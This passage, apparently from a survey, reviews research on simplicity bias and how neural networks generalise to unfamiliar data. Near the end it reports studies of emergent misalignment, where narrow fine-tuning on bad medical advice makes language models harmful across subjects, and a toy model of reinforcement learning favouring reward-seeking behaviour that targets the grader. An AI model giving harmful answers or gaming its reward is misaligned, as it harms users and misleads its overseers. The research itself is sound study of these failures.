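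Pezeshki and colleagues also propose a remedy called spectral decoupling, which replaces the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs. In their equations, this stops a strong feature from slowing the learning of a weak one. They tested it on coloured digits, where the colour agreed with the label 80% to 90% of the time in training but only 10% in the test. Test accuracy was 23.7% with ordinary training and 68.4% with spectral decoupling, close to the 73.0% of a network trained on grey digits. However, they used the test data to choose the settings.

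The network trained with the penalty still learned the colours. When the test images contained colour but no digit, both networks scored 9.4%, as expected of networks that follow the colour. The network trained with the penalty was less confident about colour, so the digit's shape could outweigh it. Pezeshki and colleagues compare the problem to a chess book that marks every best move with a red arrow. Learning to follow the arrows is harmless in itself, but it leaves the reader with no reason to learn chess.

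### Features that a network never learned and features it does not use

The randomisation test examines only a network's final answers, so it cannot show why a network ignores the photographs. The network may never have learned to recognise cars, in which case it needs new training. Or it may represent cars in its hidden layers but give them little weight in its output, and then a new output layer may be enough.

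Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested for unused features by freezing all the layers except the last and training a new last layer on a small dataset in which the spurious feature no longer predicted the label. In one experiment, a small convolutional network sorted coloured digits into five classes. The table gives its accuracy, in per cent, on the worst combination of class and colour.

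| Training images whose colour matches their class | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99.5% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 85.1 | 66.0 | 40.8 | 0 | 0 |
| After retraining the last layer | 93.8 | 92.6 | 91.6 | 80.4 | 77.3 |

A network trained without any link between colour and class scored 94.5%. So even the networks that misclassified every image in their worst group had represented much of the digits' shape. Retraining the last layer also raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on the photographs of land and water birds, and from 46.9% to 88.3% on hair colour.

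The bird networks had already trained on ImageNet, so they may have learned to recognise birds there. To reduce this problem, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks from random weights on images made of two joined halves, with a 0 or a 1 in the upper half. When the upper digit matched the class in 95% or 99% of the training images, a readout of the last-layer features recognised the lower half almost as well as a network trained on the lower half alone.

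The two-feature model suggests why a few exceptions matter so much. When the digit points to the wrong class, a network that follows the digit has an error close to 1. If 1% of the examples are like this, they contribute about 0.01 to the gradient for the photograph, ten times the 0.001 that remains in the last row of the starvation table.

When the digit matched the class perfectly, the result depended on which images were in the lower half. As a control, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on the upper digits alone, then trained readouts to recognise lower halves that these networks had never seen. The readouts reached 92.5% accuracy when the lower half was a 7 or a 9, 92.1% for coats and dresses, and 61.4% for cars and trucks. Readouts from networks trained on the joined images reached 99% for the 7s and 9s but did about as well as the controls on the other two tasks. So there is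 no good evidence that training on the original MNIST-CIFAR task taught the networks anything about the photographs.

A network can also learn just the part of a feature that its shortcut leaves undetermined. In *Neural Networks Are Implicit Decision Trees*, Du (2023) paired the digit 1 with photographs of cars and cats, and the digit 2 with photographs of dogs and trucks. The network had to name the photographed object. The digit narrowed the answer to two objects, so the network needed the photograph only to distinguish a vehicle from an animal.

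When Du paired the digits and photographs freely, the network classified 99% of the dogs with a 1 as cats, but it still told vehicles from animals 96.83% of the time. Retraining the last layer raised its accuracy on the four classes from 49.24% to 68.12%, compared with 87.75% for a network trained on the photographs alone. The network had learned to tell vehicles from animals, which the digits didn't indicate, but much of the difference between cats and dogs was missing from its last layer.

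Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, got networks to learn information about the photographs in the MNIST-CIFAR task by blocking the strongest directions learned in earlier training runs. A small network trained normally used only the digits, and the two strongest directions in its first layer detected digits. Yunis then retrained the network from new random weights and prevented each layer from using the three strongest directions it had learned before. Each new round of training blocked three more.

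After enough rounds, the networks depended on the photographs. When Yunis replaced the photographs with ones from the other class, these networks misclassified over 70% of the images, while networks from early rounds were unaffected. Accuracy on ordinary validation images fell over the rounds because the photographs are harder to classify than the digits. The same architecture can therefore learn about the photographs from the same data once the digits are no longer an easy solution.

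Readouts from the middle layers recognised the photographs with 65.1% accuracy in early rounds and 69.3% (give or take about 4 points) in late ones. This difference is weaker evidence than the change in the networks' answers. Training with Muon did not make the networks use the photographs. In larger image networks, blocking directions in this way produced ensembles no better than independently trained ones.

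These experiments do not contradict the finding of Shah and colleagues, who tested only which features the networks used, on images that always paired each class with the same digit. Most real shortcuts have exceptions, so networks may more often learn a feature without using it than fail to learn it. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022), Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues found that ordinary training produced features about as good as those from methods designed to improve accuracy on the worst-performing group. Architecture and pretraining affected feature quality much more than the training method did. Adam preserves more of a harder feature than SGD does, and long training can weaken such a feature.

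Retraining the last layer has limits even when the features exist. In ImageNet classifiers that rely on texture, training a new last layer on images with altered textures raised the share of decisions based on shape from 21.4% to 34.0%, while training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found that last-layer retraining could help the worst group in medical data but left the classifier susceptible to spurious features. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) notes that the method works only if the original training also learned the reliable features.

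### What a feature costs in bits

Exceptions matter more when there are more of them, so the size of the training set should affect which feature a network uses. Marty and colleagues predict when it will switch by treating learning as data compression. To send someone the labels of N images that they already have, you could send a model that predicts the labels, followed by corrections for its errors. A complicated model takes more bits to send, but it may need fewer corrections. The theory assumes that training finds the model with the smallest total

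model cost + N × excess cost per label

The excess cost is the average number of extra bits needed to correct the model's predictions, compared with the best possible predictions.

Suppose a model that detects grass costs 100 bits and has an excess cost of 0.5 bits per label, while one that recognises cows by shape costs 1,000 bits and has an excess cost of 0.1. The totals are equal when

100 + 0.5N = 1,000 + 0.1N

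which gives N = 2,250. With fewer images, grass is the cheaper solution, even though shape predicts the labels better. With more images, the saving on corrections pays for the more complicated model.

This account agrees with the experiments on joined images. If the digit always matches the class, relying on it adds no extra bits per label, so no amount of data makes up for the photograph's greater complexity. If the digit matches 95% of the time and the photograph always does, relying on the digit adds about 0.29 bits per label. At 99% it adds about 0.08 bits, so the switch to the photograph should need about 3.5 times as much data.

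### When more data makes the reliable feature lose

More data can favour an unreliable feature if that feature is complicated but predicts the training labels better than the reliable one. Suppose the cow photographs come from several farms, and the background reveals which farm each one shows. A model could memorise the farms and learn how the background relates to the label on each. If this model takes 5,000 bits to describe and needs no excess bits to encode the labels, it overtakes the shape model at N = 40,000, but it will probably fail on a farm it has never seen.

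| Total cost in bits | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 | N = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | **600** | 5,100 | 50,100 |
| Cow's shape | 1,100 | **2,000** | 11,000 |
| Memorised farms | 5,000 | 5,000 | **5,000** |

Training selects the reliable feature only between 2,250 and 40,000 images. Marty and colleagues call such a range a robustness window. The window would not exist if memorising the farms took only 1,200 bits. Training would then switch directly from the grass to the farms at N = 2,200, and the shape model would never require the fewest bits.

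In one test of the theory, networks were trained to decide whether a handwritten digit was at least 5. The digit's colour matched the label 75% of the time, and its shape always did. Networks trained on small datasets relied mainly on colour, and those trained on larger ones relied mainly on shape.

Another experiment tested the upper end of the window, using images in which the digit's shape predicted the label correctly only 85% of the time. The images came from two equally common sources. Each colour indicated opposite labels in the two sources, so colour alone did not predict the label. A column of pixels at the edge of each image held one of 50 patterns specific to its source. A network that memorised all 100 patterns could identify the source and then read the label from the colour without error. Reliance on the digit's shape peaked at intermediate dataset sizes, and with more data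 the networks switched to the patterns.

Marty and colleagues also varied the features and found a correlation of 0.976 between the predicted and observed switching points. Making the colour less predictive made the networks switch to shape earlier, and adding more patterns to memorise made them switch away from shape later. The theory predicts a sudden switch because each of its candidate models uses only one kind of feature, but the networks switched gradually.

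To estimate each model cost in the theory, the researchers shuffled every feature except one, trained networks on datasets of increasing size, and added up how much worse each network predicted new examples than the final network did. By this measure, a feature is simple if a network can learn it from few examples. The theory can therefore predict which feature a network will rely on from how many examples networks need to learn each one alone, but it does not explain why colour is easier to learn than shape.

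The tests used small fully connected networks and cleanly separated features. The two ends of the window also came from different experiments, so no network was seen moving from a simple shortcut to the reliable feature and then to a complicated shortcut on a single dataset. Marty and colleagues trained each network until it stopped improving. With a fixed number of training steps, more data can instead keep a network from learning a hard feature, as happened to the transformers in Paren's parity experiments.

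Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining reduces the model cost of complicated features, because the network has already learned part of what it needs. The switch to a reliable feature would then happen earlier, which fits the success of last-layer retraining on the birds. Pretraining could also reduce the model cost of a complicated unreliable feature. If the network had already learned to recognise farms during pretraining, the window in the cow example would close earlier too.

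## Tests of whether simplicity bias drives generalisation beyond the training data

The experiments with digits and photographs show that a network can depend more on a simple feature than on a reliable one, but not how far simplicity bias determines what networks do with unfamiliar data in general. A direct test would vary the strength of the bias, keep the fit to the training data the same, and measure OOD accuracy. If the fit changes too, better OOD accuracy may only mean that the model is better overall.

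The comparisons described so far fall short of this. Switching from SGD to Adam improved accuracy on data with spurious features, but changing the optimiser affects more than simplicity. The robustness window depends on changing the amount of data, and the correlations between intraclass clustering and accuracy don't involve OOD data. A few studies have tried to change the bias itself.

### Training models to disagree

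In *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (2021), Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues trained many models at once on the same data and penalised similarity between them. Their main dataset extends the joined images to four blocks: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a CIFAR-10 photograph. Each block shows one of two classes, and in the training set any one block is enough to identify the label. Each of the four test sets keeps one block informative and randomises the others.

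The penalty uses input gradients, which measure how much a model's output changes with each input feature. For every pair of models and every training example, it adds the dot product of the two gradients to the loss. Suppose the positive examples are at (1, 1) and the negative ones at (−1, −1). Two classifiers with weights (1, 0) both rely on the first feature, and their gradients have a dot product of 1. If one classifier's weights change to (0, 1), it still classifies every example correctly, but the dot product falls to 0. The two classifiers now give opposite answers for the new input (1, −1).

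The table gives the accuracy of the best model in each collection, in per cent, where guessing would score 50%.

| Training | Digit | House number | Clothing | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only this block informative | 99.7 | 89.7 | 77.4 | 68.7 |
| 32 ordinary models | 99.7 | 50.0 | 51.2 | 50.1 |
| 32 models with spectral decoupling | 99.1 | 49.8 | 50.7 | 49.9 |
| 8 models with the penalty | 97.3 | 82.1 | 59.6 | 55.8 |
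| 96 models with the penalty | 95.8 | 84.7 | 71.7 | 61.7 |

Ordinary models always relied on the digit, whatever their random starting weights. Spectral decoupling, which had reduced reliance on colour in the coloured digits, did not change this. With the new penalty, some models learned each of the other blocks, even though the architecture and images were the same.

This is good evidence that the ordinary preference for digits causes the failure on the other three test sets. It is weaker evidence about simplicity itself. Teney and colleagues changed how similar the models were, and inferred that the new ones were more complex from the premise that the ordinary model was already the simplest. The penalty also competes with the training loss, so the models may not fit the training data equally well.

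The gains were smaller on ordinary photographs. One dataset shows six activities in typical places during training, such as climbing on rock, and in different places in the test, such as climbing on ice. With 64 models, the best one's accuracy rose from 64.9% to 67.1%, but two simpler penalties, on large outputs and on large gradients, reached 67.0%. In a second test, models trained on three styles of picture had to recognise objects in a fourth. The best model's average accuracy rose from 82.9% to 84.2%.

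For these figures, Teney and colleagues used the test images themselves to choose the best model. As a check, they took the model that did best on art paintings and tested it on photographs of horses and people from a separate collection. Its score rose from 74.6 to 79.7 out of 100, so the model didn't just happen to suit one test set.

Someone still has to make the choice, because it can't be made from the training data alone. If every climber in the photographs is on rock, the same photographs could equally well be used to train a classifier of places. Teney and colleagues therefore consider outside information, such as a small OOD validation set, unavoidable. Their method only postpones the need for it until after training.

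### Learning a new activation function

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, changed the bias through the architecture by replacing the ReLU with activation functions learned for each dataset. Each function is made of straight segments joining about 50 adjustable points. An inner loop trains a network with the function held fixed, and an outer loop moves the points to reduce the loss on held-out data. Each round starts from new random weights, so the function has to work for more than one network.

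They measured complexity by total variation, which is the total amount the output rises and falls along a straight line between two training examples. Outputs of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1 along the line give a total of 1, while outputs of 0, 1, 0 and 1 give a total of 3.

For image classification, the learned activation functions hardly improved on the ReLU. When the search started from a ReLU, it ended close to the GELU, a widely used smooth variant. On the same images, however, the learned functions clearly helped when the networks had to output the class as a number, such as 7 for a picture of a 7, instead of choosing among ten options. In that setting, the more complex networks were also more accurate.

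A weaker simplicity bias also helped on many of 16 tabular datasets, where a small change in one column, such as the day of the week, can change the answer abruptly. Ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees on these datasets, and learned activation functions closed the gap. The best level of complexity varied by dataset. On 22 arithmetic tasks, such as addition that wraps around like a clock, a single activation function learned from all the tasks together averaged 61.5% accuracy, compared with 19.9% for the ReLU.

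Most of these tests measure in-distribution accuracy. The exception uses images that join a digit to a photograph, this time with ten classes. A ReLU network relied on the digits and did no better than chance on the photographs. With the same training images and the same kind of optimiser, one learned activation function made the network rely more on the photographs, and another made it rely more on the digits. The choice of activation function can therefore affect which feature a network uses.

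However, the shift depended on stopping early, because with enough training the network again relied mainly on the digits. The experiment therefore doesn't compare networks that fit the training data equally well, and it leaves open whether the new function changed which feature the network finally preferred or only delayed its preference for the digits. Teney and colleagues also selected the functions for accuracy on a validation set that already favoured one of the two features, and measured complexity afterwards. On house numbers, networks with ReLUs and networks with learned functions reached different accuracies at the same complexity, so the learned functions must have changed something besides simplicity.

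### Adjusting sensitivity to fine detail

*A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* intervenes on larger models, starting from CLIP, a family of image models trained to match pictures with captions. Lowering a setting called β below 1 makes the ReLUs in a CLIP ResNet smoother. To measure simplicity bias, the study changes either the coarse or the fine detail in an image and divides the model's sensitivity to coarse detail by its sensitivity to fine detail.

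The table shows results for a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 with different values of β. CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 contain newer pictures of the same ten classes. The corrupted images have defects such as blur, fog or noise, and the attack searches for small changes to an image that make the model misclassify it. All figures except the sensitivity ratio are accuracies in per cent.

| β | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
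|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse-to-fine sensitivity | 1.59 | 2.01 | 2.24 | 2.39 |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.0 | 96.2 | 96.4 | 96.7 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 90.2 | 90.9 | 91.4 | 92.3 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 86.0 | 86.0 | 87.7 | 87.2 |
| Corrupted images | 79.7 | 79.5 | 81.3 | 78.6 |
| Images altered by an attack (PGD) | 41.2 | 40.7 | 28.1 | 26.6 |

No single strength of the bias towards coarse detail was best for all three kinds of unfamiliar data. A stronger bias improved performance on the newer images but reduced it under adversarial attack, and an intermediate strength worked best on corrupted images.

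The gains on the newer test images may not be specific to out-of-distribution data. Between β = 1.0 and β = 0.7, the error rate fell by 17% on CIFAR-10, 21% on CIFAR-10.1 and 8% on CIFAR-10.2. A model that was better at recognising the ten classes in general could produce much the same pattern.

On photographs from wildlife cameras, the ResNet-50's in-distribution score rose from 42.5 to 46.2 when β fell to 0.9, while its out-of-distribution (OOD) score fell from 27.4 to 27.0. For a deeper ResNet, both scores rose by about 3.5 points. For a vision transformer, which needed a different way to control the bias, the OOD score rose from 24.7 to 26.6 whether the bias became stronger or weaker. The wildlife results are poor evidence for a general rule about simplicity and OOD accuracy because the differences are so irregular.

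### One hundred runs of the same training

If a general bias determined OOD behaviour, networks with the same architecture, dataset and training method should behave alike on unfamiliar data. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, tested this by fine-tuning the language model BERT 100 times on MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. Every run used the same pretrained weights, and only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final classifier varied.

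They then tested the models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose three shortcuts:

- **Overlap:** assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. This fails for "The baker thanked the pilot" and "The pilot thanked the baker".
- **Subsequence:** assume that it implies any unbroken run of its words. This fails for "The baker near the pilot laughed" and "The pilot laughed".
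- **Constituent:** assume that it implies any complete clause inside it. This fails for "If the pilot slept, the baker laughed" and "The pilot slept".

The table gives accuracy in per cent over the 100 runs. On HANS, guessing would score 50%.

| Test | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.6 | 84 | 84.8 |
| Overlap shortcut gives the wrong answer | 5 | 28 | 55 |
| Of these, subject and object swapped | 0 | 19 | 66 |
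| Subsequence shortcut gives the wrong answer | 1 | 5 | 14 |
| Constituent shortcut gives the wrong answer | 3 | 13 | 24 |

A bias common to all the runs could explain why every model did badly on the subsequence and constituent tests, and why the average score was well below chance on all three tests. It can't explain why one model got every swapped sentence wrong while another got two thirds of them right. The shared tendency towards shortcuts was strong in this experiment, but its effect on the swapped sentences also depended on chance events in training.

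McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many local minima that attract the models about equally, so small differences decide where a run ends. Later work described in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) supports this, finding that the runs that handled word order relatively well lay in a different basin of the loss from those that ignored it. McCoy and colleagues propose two remedies: models with stronger inductive biases, or training data that cover more kinds of sentence.

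Similar variation occurs when a model adapts to new, unlabelled data. Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, adapted an image classifier to blurred photographs by training it to make more confident predictions. Five runs with different random seeds reached nearly the same value of the training objective, between 0.241 and 0.249, but their accuracies ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%.

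### How other sentences change the rule for questions

The training data can determine both which rule a network learns and how much the outcome varies. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small transformers to turn statements into questions. For "The dog can chase the cat who can't swim", the network has to move "can" to the front. This answer fits both a linear rule, which moves the first auxiliary verb, and a hierarchical rule, which moves the auxiliary of the main clause.

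The two rules form different questions from "The dog who can't swim can run". The linear rule gives "Can't the dog who swim can run?", while the hierarchical rule gives "Can the dog who can't swim run?". The training set included no questions where the rules differ, so both rules fitted it perfectly. On an OOD test made up only of such questions, the hierarchical rule scores 100% and the linear rule 0%.

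Qin and colleagues also trained the networks to copy statements, and varied only those statements. All the networks reached 100% accuracy on in-distribution questions. They strongly favoured the hierarchical rule when all the copied statements had clauses embedded in the middle, but none of the 50 random seeds led to that rule when the statements had no such clauses or when there were no statements to copy.

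Qin and colleagues explain this by what the network needs to predict the copied sentences. In "The dog chases the cat who swims", each verb directly follows its subject or a word that stands for it, so nearby words are enough to predict the verb's form. In "The dog who chases the cats swims", the main verb is far from its subject, and a network that represents the sentence as a tree can predict the verb more efficiently. Once the network has this tree representation, using it for questions may add little complexity. On this view, how simple the hierarchical rule is depends on what else the network has to learn.

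When the training data mixed the two kinds of statement, the outcome often depended on the seed. Some networks settled on one rule and ended at 0% or 100% on the OOD test. Others kept switching between rules during training, although their in-distribution accuracy stayed steady. An average over seeds would therefore describe few of the networks well.

The result also depended on how many sentence structures the statements used. With fewer than five, the networks memorised how to treat each one. With 5 to 20, training was unstable, and with at least 50, it reliably led to a general rule. Greater variety could also favour the linear rule. When 99% of the copied statements were of the kind that encourages that rule, more variety in the remaining 1% made the networks settle on it more reliably.

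These experiments come closest to holding the training fit fixed, since every network answered the in-distribution questions perfectly. However, they vary the data rather than the simplicity bias. They also use artificial sentences with a 72-word vocabulary, so the exact thresholds may not apply to large language models.

### From bad medical advice to broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning a language model on harmful answers about one subject can make it give harmful answers about many others, which researchers call emergent misalignment. This raises the same question as the grammar experiments, because a model trained on bad medical advice could fit the data by giving bad advice only about medicine or by becoming harmful in general. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) report in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* that experts surveyed in advance failed to predict that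 the harmful behaviour would generalise so broadly.

To produce the narrow solution for comparison, the researchers added a penalty for changing the model's behaviour outside medicine, as described in their 2025 post, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*. The resulting models gave bad medical advice but answered general questions normally. Training can therefore reach the narrow solution, but ordinary fine-tuning ends at the broad one. Soligo and colleagues found that the broad solution was more efficient and more stable.

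A version of the two-weight model illustrates how a broad solution can be more efficient, in the sense that a smaller change to the weights is enough to fit the data. Let the harmfulness of an answer be w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The first feature is a general tendency with x₁ = 3 for every prompt, and the second marks the subject, with x₂ = 1 for medical prompts and 0 for others. Fine-tuning on medical prompts with a target of 1 requires

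3w₁ + w₂ = 1

Starting from zero, gradient flow ends at (0.3, 0.1), a change of length 0.32. The narrow solution, (0, 1), requires a change of length 1. On prompts about other subjects, the gradient flow solution gives 0.9 and the narrow solution gives 0. Penalising any change on those prompts keeps w₁ at 0, which leaves only the narrow solution.

The example assumes that the general tendency is already a strong feature of the model. If both features had a strength of 1, harmfulness on other subjects would be 0.5 instead of 0.9. A comment on the 2025 post makes a related suggestion in statistical terms. A change in personality shifts every answer in the same way, while a conditional policy requires the model to learn how the answer depends on the prompt. This resembles the tendency of networks to learn a constant output first.

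Soligo and colleagues measured and compared two solutions, and their results fit the idea that training prefers the simpler one. But they didn't test whether efficiency or stability causes the preference. Testing that would require making the narrow solution the more efficient of the two, without adding a penalty on other subjects, and seeing whether fine-tuning then stayed narrow.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, came closer to comparing models that fit the training data equally well. They varied the learning schedule to look for other solutions, but found no strong example of a model that was better behaved in general at a similar or lower training loss. They also found that a model's internal response to a question before fine-tuning helped predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. The spread of misbehaviour therefore depends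 partly on what the model learned in pretraining.

Researchers disagree about how robust the phenomenon is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also produced misalignment by narrow fine-tuning, but found that it depended on superficial properties of the data. A few well-behaved examples at first seemed to remove the misalignment almost immediately, but much of this effect came from differences in response length. After the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. The study found only limited evidence for a stable internal sign of misalignment, whereas Soligo and colleagues report isolating a concrete representation of it.

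*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the cause of the broad generalisation as contested, although the effect appears across model families and sizes. It cites work in which measured misalignment changed substantially when different judges scored the same answers. It compares each harmful dataset with a matched harmless one to separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. An explanation based on simplicity would have to account for both the differences between these datasets and the fact that some misbehaviour spreads.

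### Predictions about varied reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model tries actions and training strengthens those that earn reward. A model can earn reward through habits that suit one kind of task, or through a strategy that works on many, such as working out what the grader rewards. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to study when training favours reasoning about reward, called reward-seeking, over behaviour that earns reward without it. Its hypothesis is that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely.

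A rough calculation shows why training on varied environments could favour a general strategy. Suppose a task-specific habit starts out 1,000 times as common as a general strategy, and each grows exponentially at the same rate during training on environments where it works. If all the training uses one environment, both grow by a factor of e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000, and the habit stays 1,000 times as common. If the training is split equally among ten environments, each with its own habit, a habit grows only during its own tenth of the training, by a factor of e ≈ 2.7. The general strategy still grows by a factor of 22,000, which makes it about eight times as common as any one habit.

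The toy model in *Physics of RL* has a similar trade-off. Even if reward-seeking starts out less likely, enough additional variety can make it dominate by the end. The boundary between the two outcomes is close to a straight line when starting probability and variety are both plotted on logarithmic scales.

These predictions come from simplified models, unlike the measurements on fine-tuned models. They could be tested by training similar models with the same amount of computation on more and less varied environments, then measuring reward-seeking on tasks outside both sets. The grammar experiments provide some indirect support, since greater variety made networks switch from memorising cases to using a general rule. They also suggest that the predictions are limited, because variety alone did not determine which general rule the networks learned.

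### Does simplicity explain generalisation at all?

All these tests are about whether a preference for simple solutions changes what a network does. Whether a solution's simplicity is any reason to expect it to be right is a separate dispute. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that many explanations of deep learning identify an implicit bias, describe it as a preference for simplicity, and then assume that such a preference is good. That assumption resembles Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations, but in their view it lacks the proof that supported the classical version.

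The classical guarantee depends only on the capacity of the whole class, so the individual models don't have to be simple. The guarantee applies in full to a class of ten extremely complicated functions, because a class that small has low capacity. The functions sin(αx) have only one adjustable number, α, but the class has infinite capacity because a suitable α can fit arbitrarily many points with any labels.

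The best reply comes from bounds that assign a guarantee to each model according to its description length. Fix a code for models before seeing the data, with no model's code forming the start of another's. Suppose that a trained model has a code of K bits and fits all m training examples. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, its error on new data from the same source is at most

(K·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

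With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.01, a model of 5,000 bits has an error of at most about 7%. A model that fits 50,000 random labels from ten classes typically needs about 166,000 bits, for which the bound exceeds 100% and so guarantees nothing. The formula distinguishes the two cases in the random-label experiment without assuming that the world is simple.

Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that bounds of this kind work only if the models that fit the data happen to be short in the chosen code. A complicated function could be short in another code, and the same theorem would then apply to it. The proof relies on the fact that only a few models can have short codes, much as the classical proof relies on a class of limited capacity.

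This answer limits what the reply can explain but doesn't refute it. If someone fixes a code in advance and a trained network has a short description in that code, the guarantee holds for that network, but it doesn't explain why such a short model can fit real data. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* also notes that too strong a bias towards simplicity would make complex functions hard to find. The same calculation isn't feasible for large networks, so the paper's account of them relies on their similarity to smaller systems.

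Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss three ways to fill the gap. The first is to assume that the world is simple, which they find hard to defend as a general claim and of little help as an explanation. The second is to suppose that people collect and organise data in ways that leave simple patterns for a network to find. The third is to look for assumptions that hold in particular domains, such as regularities in the statistics of natural images. The experiments with learned activation functions favour the third approach, since the ReLU suited image classification but was unsuited to many of the tabular datasets.

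Even resolving this dispute fully would not settle how models generalise to out-of-distribution data, because both the classical guarantee and the bound based on description length assume that new examples come from the same distribution as the training set. A short rule that recognises cows by the grass around them could satisfy either guarantee for photographs taken on pastures, but neither guarantee would apply to a photograph of a cow on a beach.
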